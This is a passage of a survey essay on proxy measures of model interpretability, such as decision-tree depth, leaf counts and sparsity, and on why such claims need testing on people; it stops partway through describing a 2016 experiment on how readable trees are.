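# Proxy measures of interpretability, such as tree depth, and the case for testing on people

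## What interpretability is and three ways to test it

A machine learning model is interpretable if a person can understand how it arrives at its predictions. People want interpretability mostly where predictions have consequences for somebody, as in medicine, credit scoring and the courts, and a large research field tries to build interpretable models. Interpretability is hard to measure because it depends on what people understand, and experiments with people take time and money. Many researchers therefore report a number they can compute from the model alone, such as the number of questions in a decision tree, rules in a rule set or features in a formula. Such a number is a *proxy measure*, a stand-in for interpretability.

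In *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*, Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek (2023) trained decision trees on a benchmark of tabular datasets. One dataset, from the US court risk-assessment tool COMPAS, is used to predict whether a defendant will re-offend within two years. They limited every tree to a depth of four, so each prediction takes at most four questions. They called this "a reasonable threshold for interpretability" and noted that such a tree fits on an A4 page. They then measured the accuracy of the whole model and of its worst leaf (a leaf is an end point of the tree, where the prediction is made). The worst leaf was, on average, about seven percentage points more accurate than in trees grown by CART, the standard algorithm. None of the experiments in the main text tested the trees on people. Even so, in the caption to a plot of the two accuracies, they credit the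 new model with "better interpretability compared to any standard decision tree".

These results show that the tree is small and that its weakest rule is right more often than the weakest rule of a CART tree. The accuracies don't measure whether a judge using the printed tree would follow it correctly or notice where it goes wrong. Nemecek and colleagues do cite one psychology paper, by Feldman in 2000 on human concept learning, according to which people can understand logical rules with a complexity of up to five to nine, counted roughly in conditions. A single path through a depth-four tree has at most four conditions, so it is within that limit, but the whole tree has up to sixteen such paths and can easily exceed it.

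### The models in question

A decision tree is a chart of questions. The first is about one feature of the case, such as whether the defendant is under 23, and each answer determines the next question until the path reaches a leaf. *Tree depth* is the largest number of questions on any path. With two possible answers to each question, a tree of depth *d* has at most 2^*d* leaves, or 16 at depth four and 64 at depth six. Researchers set different limits on depth, though two recent papers both use six. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) chose that limit, reasoning that deeper trees typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) uses the same limit, citing earlier work as precedent.

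A rule set is a collection of if-then statements, such as "if the defendant is under 23 and has no more than three prior counts, predict re-offending." Each leaf of a tree amounts to one such rule. Converting a rule set into a tree can add complexity. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) gives an example in which a tree needs a depth of four to represent two rules with three conditions each. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. It is *sparse* if most of the weights are zero, which leaves the reader only a few terms to consider.

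All of these can make predictions themselves. A *surrogate model* instead imitates an opaque model, such as a neural network, which still makes the actual predictions. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) describes how the LIME method builds one. LIME makes altered copies of a single input, records the opaque model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. That linear model serves as an explanation of how the opaque model behaves near the original input. Other methods fit a decision tree to an entire neural network. One of them, DeepRED, produces trees that follow the network closely but can be quite large.

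Researchers call a model "intrinsically interpretable" if people can supposedly read it as it stands, and call an explanation "post-hoc" if it is added to a finished model. They often apply the first label to a whole class of models without further argument. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) uses a tree of maximum depth four as the reference for an informal check on post-hoc explanations, on the grounds that decision trees are intrinsically interpretable. Lipton had already argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, since a deep enough tree or an unwieldy enough rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

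### Understanding, simulating and faithfulness

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". They concede that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. Their definition of interpretability is loose, but it depends on what a human can understand, so nobody can determine whether a model meets it by inspecting the model alone.

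Lipton offers a stricter criterion, *simulatability*. A model is simulatable if a person can use the input and the model's parameters to work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. He admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition confine the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude, which is still a wide range. He also notes that simulatability may have two meanings for trees, because the total number of nodes can grow much faster than the length of the path that any one case takes. A person may therefore be able to check one decision in a tree that has too many nodes to grasp as a whole.

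*Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) builds trees in which a question can have more than two answers. This raises accuracy while keeping paths short, but it produces more leaves than other single-tree methods. The trees therefore score well on path length and worse on leaf count, and neither measure shows whether a reader would be affected more by the short paths or the extra leaves.

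*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, whether or not anyone understands it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They describe a judge who sees a prediction of re-offending with an explanation and believes the explanation gives the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge acts on reasons that had no part in the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this may be the worst case.

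An explanation can be completely faithful to a model and still be useless to a reader. Gilpin and colleagues point out that one can always give a complete account of a neural network by printing all its parameters and operations. For ResNet, an image classifier, that means about 50 million parameters and some ten billion operations per image. An explanation can also be easy to read but unfaithful, which is the risk with the shallow trees of Nemecek and colleagues. To recover accuracy, they can attach a further model to each leaf, built with XGBoost, a method that combines many trees. The shallow tree agrees with these added models in only 62.3% of cases on average, and in the rest it gives a different answer from the system.

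Their leaf accuracy measures whether a rule is true of the world. For example, the rule about defendants under 23 with up to three prior counts holds for 60% of the people it covers in the test data. That is worth knowing, but it doesn't measure faithfulness. It doesn't measure understanding either, because a person can fully understand a false rule.

Researchers also assess faithfulness through proxies, because they cannot directly observe how a language model reaches its output. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), their conclusions can vary by task and model.

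### Why anyone wants interpretability

Doshi-Velez and Kim do not think that every system needs interpretability. Ad servers and machines that sort letters by postal code do without it, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because long use has given people good reason to trust the system. They argue that the need arises from *incompleteness*, which means that something important is missing from the formal specification of the problem. A lender may want a fair classifier but be unable to write down everything that fairness requires. A clinical system may optimise cholesterol control and ignore whether patients will keep to the treatment. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, such as the error in an estimate of a missile's position, which engineers can quantify and reason about.

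Lipton's diagnosis is much the same, and he illustrates it with a case from Caruana and colleagues (2015). A model for predicting death from pneumonia assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This was correct in the data because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. But if a hospital used the model for triage, asthma patients would lose the treatment that had kept them alive. A test on held-out records from the same hospitals would not expose the problem, but someone who read the model and knew some medicine might notice it.

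If interpretability is meant to let people catch what the formal objective left out, the natural test is whether they catch it. Tree depth, however, is another formal objective. Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples of incompleteness include algorithms that optimise "a proxy function for the ultimate goal", and an algorithm that keeps trees shallow so that people can understand them fits that description well.

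### Three levels of evaluation

*Application-grounded evaluation*, in Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, tests a system with its intended users doing the real task. For a system meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use it to diagnose patients, and the experimenter checks whether the explanations help them, for instance by leading them to identify more errors. An important baseline is how much explanations written by other people help. This kind of evaluation gives the strongest evidence and is the most expensive.

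*Human-grounded evaluation* still uses people but simplifies the task, so that laypeople can replace specialists. In one such test, *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. This roughly measures what Lipton calls simulatability. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person must say what change to the input would change the output.

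*Functionally-grounded evaluation* uses a formal definition of interpretability in place of people. For example, *Interpretable Clustering Ensemble* (2025) compares the interpretability of clustering algorithms using only the maximum depth of each tree and the average depth of its leaves. The paper's new algorithm beat one rival on both measures and fell slightly behind another.

Doshi-Velez and Kim call this last kind of evaluation "most appropriate" once researchers have already validated the class of models, or the regulariser, for example in human-grounded experiments. (A regulariser is a penalty, often on complexity, that a training algorithm weighs against accuracy.) They add that it "may also be appropriate" when a method is not yet mature or when experiments on human subjects would be unethical. Prior validation is the main condition, and both of their sample experiments for this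 level include a note that the human experiments must already have been run. Molnar's textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability* sets the same condition, saying that depth can serve as a tree's score if, for example, the end users are already known to understand decision trees.

They also don't name a depth at which a tree becomes interpretable. Their paper uses the phrase "depth less than 4" in an example, where they imagine a large table with real tasks as rows and methods as columns. One cell would record how well a tree of that depth helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30. Somebody would have to run an experiment with doctors to fill in that cell.

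Their general rule is that "the claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation." A paper about a particular application needs a test in that application, or a human experiment on a closely related task. A paper about better optimising a class of models for some definition of interpretability needs only functionally-grounded evaluation. Park and colleagues follow this rule well. They claim higher accuracy under a limit on depth, call path length a proxy for the effort of inspection, report the leaf counts that weaken their case, and state that no single global measure of complexity can fully capture interpretability. Nemecek and colleagues have matching evidence for their claim about leaf accuracy, but not for their claim of "better interpretability".

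Billa and colleagues compared sixteen methods on 216 datasets and measured interpretability by counting non-zero coefficients in linear models and nodes in trees. They defend this choice by arguing that human evaluations lack consensus and are nearly impossible to standardise across different kinds of model. That defence is reasonable at this scale, and they sensibly compare sizes only within one family of models. But they also make a claim about people when they write that the counts provide "bounds on the cognitive effort" of understanding a model.

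The rule also has a loophole. An author who declares that interpretability means low depth has adopted "some definition" and can then satisfy the rule by computing depth. Only the demand for prior validation prevents this, so it matters a great deal whether anyone has validated depth on people, for which tasks, and within what range.

### Three meanings of "proxy"

The word "proxy" is confusing in this literature because writers use it for different things. Doshi-Velez and Kim use "quantifiable proxy" for a property such as sparsity, and they subtitle functionally-grounded evaluation "No humans, proxy tasks". Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, use "proxy task" for a test on people, in which participants saw a picture of a plate of food with an explanation and had to predict what an AI would decide about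 its fat content. They place this task closer to human-grounded evaluation. Gilpin and colleagues use "proxy model" for a surrogate.

A LIME explanation can involve all these senses of "proxy" at once. The number of non-zero weights is a proxy for how readable the explanation is, the explanation is itself a proxy for the opaque model, and a volunteer who uses it to predict the model's outputs is doing a proxy task.

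This report uses plainer, separate names for them. A *proxy measure* is always a number computed without human subjects, and a *size measure* is a proxy measure that counts parts, such as levels, leaves, rules or features. A *simplified task* is what people do in a human-grounded experiment. A *surrogate model* is a model that imitates an opaque one. "Surrogate" has a different meaning in optimisation. In *DT-PBO* (2025), for example, the tree is a "surrogate" for a person's unknown preferences, which the algorithm infers from choices between pairs of options.

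## Size measures: how they are computed and optimised

Size measures are easy to compute but often conflict, since a tree with few levels can have many leaves and a short list of rules can contain very long rules. This matters more when researchers build a measure into training, because the algorithm then makes the model small only by that measure.

### What each measure counts

In a decision tree, let *q*(*x*) be the number of questions on the path that an input *x* follows from the top of the tree to a leaf. Maximum depth is the length of the longest path, even if hardly any inputs follow it:

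depth = max *q*(*x*)

Average path length is the mean over a set of *N* inputs:

average path length = (1/*N*) · Σ *q*(*xₙ*)

Average path length depends on the inputs as well as the tree, so the same tree can have a different average in two hospitals with different patients. *Falling Trees* (2026) reports this quantity as "decision sparsity".

If every question in a tree has two answers, a tree with *L* leaves has *L* − 1 questions and 2*L* − 1 nodes, counting both questions and leaves as nodes. For these trees, it makes no real difference whether a paper reports leaves, questions or nodes.

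The number of distinct features per path counts each feature once, however many questions refer to it. A path with the conditions "over 23", "under 40" and "more than three prior counts" has length three but only two distinct features, age and prior counts. Fewer is not obviously better. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* argues that repeated questions about one feature make it harder to see how the model treats that feature. If so, a path with two distinct features could be harder to follow than one of the same length with three.

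For a linear model with weights *w*, the usual measure is the number of features whose weight is not zero:

‖*w*‖₀ = the number of *j* for which *wⱼ* ≠ 0

The size of a rule set has two components, the number of rules and the number of conditions in each rule. Authors sometimes add up the conditions across all rules, but two rules with six conditions each then have the same total as six rules with two each.

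One can also count the operations a person would need to run the model by hand on one input. For a tree, this is the number of questions on the input's path. A linear model with *k* non-zero weights and a constant term needs *k* multiplications, *k* additions and a final comparison with a threshold. A small neural network with two inputs, layers of 100, 100 and 10 units and one output needs more than 11,000 multiplications. Every kind of model has operations, unlike leaves or weights, so this count can be used to compare different kinds. But it treats a yes/no question and a multiplication of two long decimals as equal work.

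### Two trees with the same answers

Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, compare two trees for soldiers at a checkpoint deciding whether an approaching vehicle is hostile. Both trees use the same three yes/no questions in the same order: whether the vehicle has several occupants, whether it slows down or stops, and whether there are other signs of a threat, such as intelligence reports. The trees give identical answers in all eight possible cases.

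In the first tree, which Keller and colleagues call fast-and-frugal, the soldier can stop after any question. If a vehicle has several occupants, the soldier classifies it as non-hostile and asks nothing further. If the driver is alone and doesn't slow down, the soldier classifies the vehicle as hostile. If the driver is alone and does slow down, the soldier asks the third question, and classifies the vehicle as hostile if there are other signs of a threat and non-hostile if there are none. The second tree, the complete tree, takes the soldier through all three questions every time, even when the first answer is enough to classify the vehicle.

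Four of the eight cases involve several occupants and need one question in the fast-and-frugal tree. Two cases need two questions and two need three. If all eight are equally likely, the average path length is (4 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 3) / 8 = 1.75, compared with 3 in the complete tree.

| Measure | Fast-and-frugal tree | Complete tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum depth | 3 | 3 |
| Different features | 3 | 3 |
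| Questions in the whole tree | 3 | 7 |
| Leaves, or rules if each leaf becomes a rule | 4 | 8 |
| Conditions in all the rules together | 9 | 24 |
| Average path length | 1.75 | 3 |

These trees have the same depth and use the same number of features. The fast-and-frugal tree does better on all the other measures, by varying amounts. Average path length also depends on the traffic. If nine out of ten vehicles carry only a driver, and the other two questions still split the cases evenly, the fast-and-frugal tree needs 2.35 questions on average and loses nearly half of its advantage, even though the tree itself is unchanged.

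Keller and colleagues count "fixed parameters", and get four for the smaller tree and eight for the larger one. The four are two questions and two exits, while the eight are all class labels, so the two totals measure different things. Counting both questions and labels would give seven and fifteen. Authors thus have a lot of freedom in deciding what to count, though this doesn't affect Keller and colleagues' prediction that people would do better with the fast-and-frugal tree, which their experiment supported.

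Depth and average path length can rank two trees in opposite orders. For example, a complete tree with eight leaves has a depth and an average path length of three. A chain with eight leaves, in which each question leads either to a leaf or to the next question, has a depth of seven, but its average path length is just under two if half of the remaining inputs leave at each question. An author choosing the more interpretable tree must first decide whether rare long paths matter. Lage and colleagues (2018) also found that the best model can differ between measures.

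### How a measure enters training

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the general problem as follows, for a model *f* and training cases *z*₁ to *zₙ*:

minimise (1/*n*) · Σ Loss(*f*, *zᵢ*) + *C* · InterpretabilityPenalty(*f*), subject to InterpretabilityConstraint(*f*)

The loss measures how badly the model fits the data. The penalty is a soft limit, since the model may grow if its accuracy improves enough, and the number *C* sets how much improvement is required. The constraint is a hard limit, such as the maximum depth of four that Nemecek and colleagues imposed on their trees.

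Rudin and colleagues suggest that either the user chooses *C* by stating how much accuracy they would give up, or the researcher chooses it by cross-validation, trying several values and testing the resulting models on held-out data. Cross-validation is more convenient, but it selects for predictive accuracy without any input from the model's readers. Rudin and colleagues also warn that a solution to the problem may not be interpretable enough for practical use.

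For linear models, the obvious penalty is the number of non-zero weights. This is awkward to minimise because the number jumps by one whenever a weight reaches zero. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) lists the usual workarounds, including LASSO, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights. That sum changes smoothly as a weight shrinks, and minimising it tends to push many weights to exactly zero. Newer mixed-integer methods use the count itself.

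*Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* (2020) penalises the size of a rule set by multiplying it by a fixed weight and adding the result to the number of misclassified cases, including those that no rule covers. If the weight is too high, the best solution can be an empty rule set, which is as small as a model can be and explains nothing. A size measure is therefore informative only alongside some requirement on accuracy.

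### Charging for every leaf

The standard tree algorithm, CART, is greedy. It picks the best first question, then the best question for each of the two resulting groups, and never goes back. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, point out that after a poor question near the top, the algorithm may spend many further questions undoing the damage. They search for the tree that minimises

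*R* = *ℓ* + *λH*

where *ℓ* is the fraction of training cases that the tree gets wrong, *H* is its number of leaves and *λ* is the charge per leaf.

Suppose *λ*, the penalty per leaf, is 0.01. A tree with five leaves and an error of 20% scores 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. A tree with eight leaves and an error of 18% scores 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26, which is worse, because the three extra leaves correct only 2% of the cases. An extra leaf improves the score only if it corrects more than 1% of the training data.

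The search is difficult because there are so many possible trees. Hu and colleagues calculate that just ten yes/no features allow about five million trees of depth three and nearly 10²¹ of depth four. Their algorithm avoids searching most of them by using branch and bound. It takes a partly grown tree, fixes some of its leaves and leaves the others open to be split further. Errors in the fixed leaves will remain however the tree grows, and growth can only increase the penalty for leaves. The errors in the fixed leaves plus the current leaf penalty, *λH*, therefore give a minimum score for every tree that could grow from this one. If that minimum is no better than the best score found so far for a complete tree, the algorithm discards all those trees at once.

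The penalty for each leaf also narrows the search in other ways. A question adds at least one leaf, which adds at least *λ* to the score. It can correct at most half of the cases that reach it, since a leaf in its place would already give the majority answer. Every question in an optimal tree must therefore cover at least 2*λ* of the training data, or two per cent in the example. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020), which introduced a successor algorithm called GOSDT, includes a limit on the number of leaves, equal to the best score so far divided by *λ*. After finding a tree with a score of 0.25, the algorithm can exclude any tree with more than 25 leaves.

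This work produces better trees by its own standard. In an example from Rudin and colleagues on Monk 2, a classic test dataset, CART built a tree with 16 leaves and a test accuracy of 69.44%, while GOSDT found one with nine leaves and 73.15%. Size and accuracy give no reason to prefer the CART tree here, whatever one thinks of leaf count as a measure of interpretability.

Papers differ in which measure of size they penalise. *MurTree* (2020) penalises each question instead of each leaf and traces this objective to the original CART work of 1984. A penalty of the same size leads to the same best tree either way, because the numbers of leaves and questions differ by exactly one. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) explains that most algorithms for optimal trees limit depth because this makes the problem much easier. It argues that a penalty on leaves would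 be preferable, since nobody knows the best depth in advance and, at any given depth, fewer leaves are better.

Hu and colleagues found a clear case of the problem in BinOCT, an algorithm that fixes the depth and fills in the complete tree. A binary tree with eight leaves can have 429 shapes, but only one is complete, so BinOCT has far fewer trees to search. However, it sometimes adds leaves only to complete the shape. The complete tree from the checkpoint has the same fault.

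*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) combines a penalty per leaf with a maximum depth. The resulting trees still depend heavily on the size of the penalty. *Learning Sparse Decision Trees via Transformer Variational Auto-Encoders* (2026) tries penalties from 0.0001 to 0.01 for GOSDT, with a maximum depth of five. On a training set of 1,000 cases, a new leaf must correct more than ten cases at the highest penalty, but only one at the lowest.

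### Tree regularisation of neural networks

Neural networks have no leaves to count. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, found a way to apply a size measure to them all the same. Their method, *tree regularisation*, trains a network in such a way that a small decision tree can imitate it. They minimise

Σ loss(*yₙ*, *ŷₙ*) + *λ* · Ω(*W*)

where *yₙ* is the correct answer for case *n*, *ŷₙ* is the network's prediction, *W* stands for all the weights of the network, and Ω(*W*) is a penalty. They compute the penalty in three steps:

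1. Run the network with its current weights on a reference set of training inputs, and turn each prediction into a yes or a no.
2. Fit a decision tree to these yes/no predictions. The true answers play no part at this stage, because the tree is supposed to imitate the network, mistakes included.
3. Send the reference inputs through the tree and count the questions for each one. The mean is Ω(*W*).

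If only a complicated tree can imitate the network, the paths are long and the penalty is high. Wu and colleagues chose average path length because a person simulating a tree by hand follows one path for each input. They considered counting nodes, but a node count might penalise an accurate tree that has short paths for most inputs and a complicated branch for a few unusual ones.

Networks learn by gradient descent, which can't optimise this penalty directly. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would change the objective. Most tiny changes leave all the yes/no predictions the same, so the fitted tree and its path length stay the same too, and there is no slope to follow. A change that flips a prediction can make a different tree fit best, which causes the path length to jump.

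Wu and colleagues solve this with a second, much smaller neural network that estimates the path length directly from the weights. (They call it a surrogate, but it imitates the penalty and has nothing to do with the tree that imitates the main network.) Its input is the full list of the main network's weights, and its output is a single number, Ω̂(*W*). To train it, they collect *J* examples of weights, compute the true path length for each by the three steps above, and choose the parameters *ξ* of the small network to minimise

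Σ [Ω(*Wⱼ*) − Ω̂(*Wⱼ*, *ξ*)]² + *ε* · ‖*ξ*‖²

The first term is the squared error of the estimates, and the second keeps the parameters small. The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so Wu and colleagues can use Ω̂ in place of Ω and train the main network by gradient descent.

Getting enough examples to train the estimator is hard because the main network can have thousands of weights and each training step supplies only one new example. Wu and colleagues added randomly drawn weights and weights from separate runs without the penalty. They dropped older examples from the training run as the weights moved away from their starting values. They needed only 50 examples for the artificial tasks and 100 for the real ones. The extra computing time was also modest. On a speech recognition task, one pass through the data took 2,116 seconds with an ordinary penalty on the weights and 3,977 seconds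 when it included retraining the estimator. Since they retrained the estimator only once in 25 passes, the average was 2,191 seconds.

They tested the method on artificial data, speech recordings and the records of patients with sepsis and HIV. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one. In one artificial task, tree-regularised networks reached an AUC of about 0.9 when the trees imitating them had an average path length of 10, while networks with ordinary penalties needed a path length of more than 25. On the sepsis data, tree regularisation raised AUC by between 0.05 and 0.1 for path lengths from two to ten.

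The tree imitated the network imperfectly, agreeing with it on 81% to 93% of test examples, depending on the task. Agreement was lowest for predicting deaths in hospital among sepsis patients, where a doctor who followed the tree correctly would be wrong about the network's prediction in about one example out of five.

Wu and colleagues claim in their abstract that the resulting models are "easier for humans to simulate" than those with ordinary penalties, but they didn't run a controlled test in which people tried to simulate them. Their evidence is the shorter paths and comments from clinicians. A sepsis specialist found one tree sensible because all of its features measured breathing. Another tree puzzled him because it predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure, and this led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. Discoveries like this make interpretability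 useful, but this is one expert's reaction, without a comparison to the trees from other networks. Wu and colleagues also describe trees with path lengths of up to 25 as small enough to simulate by hand, but give no evidence that anyone can do so reliably. Doshi-Velez co-authored this paper, and in the same year she and Kim made prior validation with people the main condition for relying on a proxy measure.

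*Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019), a longer account, deals with networks that no single small tree can imitate well. The method divides the inputs into regions that mean something to the user, such as surgical and non-surgical patients, and trains the network to favour behaviour that a small tree can imitate in each. This is plausible, because doctors reason differently about different groups of patients. But the whole explanation then consists of several trees, and the path length within one region does not measure the work of learning the others.

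### The case for size measures

Size measures take almost no effort to compute, and two researchers who count the leaves of the same tree will get the same number. Experiments with people have neither advantage. Billa and colleagues compared 3,456 combinations of method and dataset, too many for any laboratory to test each one on a reasonable number of participants. Algorithms such as tree regularisation need even more evaluations because they have to score the network repeatedly during training, so the only practical option for them is a measure that a computer can calculate.

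The comparisons are also fairly safe within one class of models. If two trees use the same features and give the same answers, and the only difference is that one has unnecessary branches, people are unlikely to find the larger one easier. Keller and colleagues restrict their use of size in this way, comparing parameter counts because two of their models are trees and the third, a table, is laid out very much like the complete tree.

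Rudin and colleagues make the most developed argument for small models. They claim that many different models are usually about equally accurate on tabular data with meaningful features, and that some of these models are likely to be simple. So an analyst can often use a small model with little or no loss of accuracy. Their main example is COMPAS, which can require more than 130 input variables, although a very sparse tree with only a couple of variables seems to predict re-offending just as well. People enter such variables by hand, and they make more typing errors in 130 fields than in five.

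That last advantage doesn't depend on anyone understanding the model. Neither does a statistical advantage that Hu and colleagues mention, which is that for a given error on the training data, a smaller model has a better guarantee about its error on new data. Researchers can therefore have excellent reasons to minimise leaves without knowing whether people find smaller trees easier to understand.

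Rudin and colleagues also give reasons for sparsity that concern the reader. They write that people can handle only 7 ± 2 "cognitive entities" at once, citing a 1956 psychology paper by Miller, and that sparse models make it easier to find errors and to work out how a prediction would change with a different input. They add that practitioners in healthcare and criminal justice sometimes have to memorise the model, which makes sparsity necessary.

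The limit on working memory applies most directly to memorising. Someone following a printed tree can forget each question after answering it, so a path of twelve questions might be tedious but manageable. Someone who wants to know what the whole tree does has to combine many paths, and even a depth of three may be too much. The figure 7 ± 2 therefore doesn't translate into a maximum depth unless the reader's task is specified. It also applies to whatever the reader handles as one item, which psychologists call a chunk. A size measure counts each condition separately, but for an experienced doctor, four conditions that together describe a familiar syndrome may be a single chunk.

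Rudin and colleagues call sparsity one component of interpretability among several. They say that more sparsity is not always better, since people may distrust a model that seems too simple for a complicated problem. For loan decisions, they suggest feeding the results of several small models, such as ones for length of credit and history of default, into a larger one. Rudin had already written in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that no single definition of interpretability could work in every domain. Her group produces many models that satisfy the known constraints, lets experts in the field choose among them, and uses the experts' reasons to refine the measure of interpretability.

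### Smaller trees with harder questions

Recent papers on tree algorithms often keep the size measure and drop that procedure. *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees* (2026) treats a hard cap on the number of leaves as the interpretability constraint, and describes optimal trees, which are more accurate for the same number of leaves, as "strictly improving the interpretability-accuracy trade-off". This follows if interpretability means having few leaves. *Learning Sparse Decision Trees via Transformer Variational Auto-Encoders* plots each algorithm by its predictive score and number of leaves, which is a fair comparison, but only of those two quantities.

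Some papers change the questions themselves, which is more troubling. In an ordinary tree, a question compares one feature with one threshold, such as whether age is below 23. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* replaces the threshold with a curve, called a shape function, which can send several separate ranges of the feature to the same side. To classify a small artificial dataset perfectly, an ordinary tree needs six questions and a depth of four, while the new tree needs two questions and a depth of two.

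The boundaries between the classes are now inside the two shape functions, which the algorithm builds with small decision trees that the main tree's depth doesn't include. The paper also proves that there is no limit to how much smaller the new kind of tree can be than an ordinary one, using the example of a single feature whose values alternate between two classes. An ordinary tree needs more questions as the number of alternations grows, but the new kind needs only a fixed number. Its measured size would be the same with a thousand alternations as with ten, although its shape function would be a hundred times more complicated.

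People might still prefer a tree with curves. The paper argues that a curve on a page can be easier to take in than the same feature at four levels of a tree, and it cites empirical evidence that depth and the number of leaves affect how well people understand trees. But evidence about trees with simple thresholds doesn't automatically apply to trees with curves, and the paper's experiments on its own trees compare accuracy and size without testing whether people can read the shape functions.

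*Literati* (2026) searches for optimal trees of the same type. It says that interpretability is highly sensitive to depth and the number of leaves, and it evaluates richer questions by comparing accuracy with leaf counts. On the Avila dataset, trees with somewhat richer questions needed 25 leaves to match the accuracy of ordinary trees with 35. On the Rice dataset, they needed 20 instead of 40. The comparison used accuracy on the training data, so it doesn't show how the trees would perform on new cases. It also involved no readers, and leaf counts alone can't show whether readers gain more from fewer leaves than they lose from harder questions.

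Tree researchers recognise another form of this problem in oblique trees, which split on weighted sums of several features and can be very shallow. Hu and colleagues leave these trees out because they can be less interpretable, and the paper on shape functions criticises them for the same reason. Both judgements are sensible, but neither can be made from depth or leaf counts alone.

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, go furthest in identifying interpretability with depth. Given a classifier and a set of simple questions, they look for the shallowest tree of those questions that approximates the classifier to a given accuracy. Roughly speaking, they call the classifier interpretable if the required depth stays within a limit that depends on the accuracy but not on the data. They prove the surprising mathematical result that, if the questions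 are simple enough in a technical sense, a classifier that meets any such limit also meets a constant one, which holds for every level of accuracy. But the constant can be any number, so a classifier that always needs a tree of depth 500 is interpretable by this definition.

### Units, redundant conditions and meaning

Some models explain a prediction by its similarity to a few typical examples, called prototypes. A linear model with three features and a model with three prototypes both have a size of three. If the prototypes are patients from the sepsis data, each comes with 35 vital signs and laboratory results for every hour, and a reader may have to look at more than a hundred values. If they are photographs of birds, the reader may need only a glance. One cannot work out from the models how many features a prototype is equivalent to, because that depends on how people process each.

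The length of a single path can also be misleading. In *On Explaining Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) pointed out that a path may contain conditions that the prediction doesn't need. The checkpoint trees have many such conditions. In the complete tree, a vehicle with several occupants reaches its leaf after three answers, although the first is enough to determine the prediction.

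Even the fast-and-frugal tree has redundant conditions. One path classifies a lone driver who slows down and shows other signs of a threat as hostile. The slowing down is unnecessary, since a lone driver with other signs of a threat is hostile either way. Another path classifies a lone driver who slows down and shows no other signs as non-hostile. Here the number of occupants is unnecessary, since every vehicle that slows down and shows no other signs is non-hostile. The shortest sufficient reasons for the eight cases average 1.5 conditions, compared with average path lengths of 1.75 and 3.

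A redundant condition can mislead the reader. A soldier who reads the full path might think that slowing down contributed to the verdict of "hostile", and a driver might think that behaving differently would have helped. Average path length correctly measures the work of following the tree, but it overstates how much information the answer depends on. An explanation for the driver should probably omit the redundant condition, but the soldier still has to answer that question unless the tree is changed.

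None of these measures depends on what the features mean. If someone replaced "several occupants" with "feature 17 is above 0.4" in the fast-and-frugal tree, its depth, number of leaves and average path length would stay the same, but a soldier would need a list of definitions to use it. Rudin and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that uses only a few pixels. It would be extremely sparse, but they doubt that anyone would find it interpretable, because a pixel means nothing by itself.

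The order of the rules can also matter. Rudin and colleagues describe rule lists in which each rule must predict a lower risk than the one before it, so that the most urgent cases come first. They consider these lists more interpretable and more useful in practice. Size does not reflect this order, since a list with rules of the same lengths but without the order has the same size. Requiring the order can even make a list longer, because it rules out some of the most compact solutions. An algorithm that minimises only the number of rules would then choose the list without the order.

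## Experiments on whether smaller models are easier to use

People who minimise a measure of model size to help readers assume that smaller models are easier to use. Researchers have tested this assumption in a modest number of experiments by giving people trees, rules, tables or formulas and recording how quickly and accurately they answered questions, how much they remembered, or which model they preferred. Larger models usually slowed people down. The effect on accuracy was much less consistent, and in a few studies people did better with larger models.

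### Speed and the length of the path

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, tested which properties of a decision tree make questions about it harder to answer. Their trees had between 3 and 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals, birds and reptiles, using features such as whether an animal lays eggs or has a backbone. They chose animals because every participant would know enough about them. The 69 participants were data-mining experts, students and other IT specialists in Slovenia and Croatia; 52 of them answered all 98 questions, and 17 did only the first task.

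The participants did four timed tasks:

- classify an animal with the tree;
- say which features would have to change, and which would have to stay the same, for the tree to put the animal in a different class;
- check whether the tree agreed with a general statement about a class, such as amphibians;
- find an unusual property within a class, such as the inability of some birds to fly.

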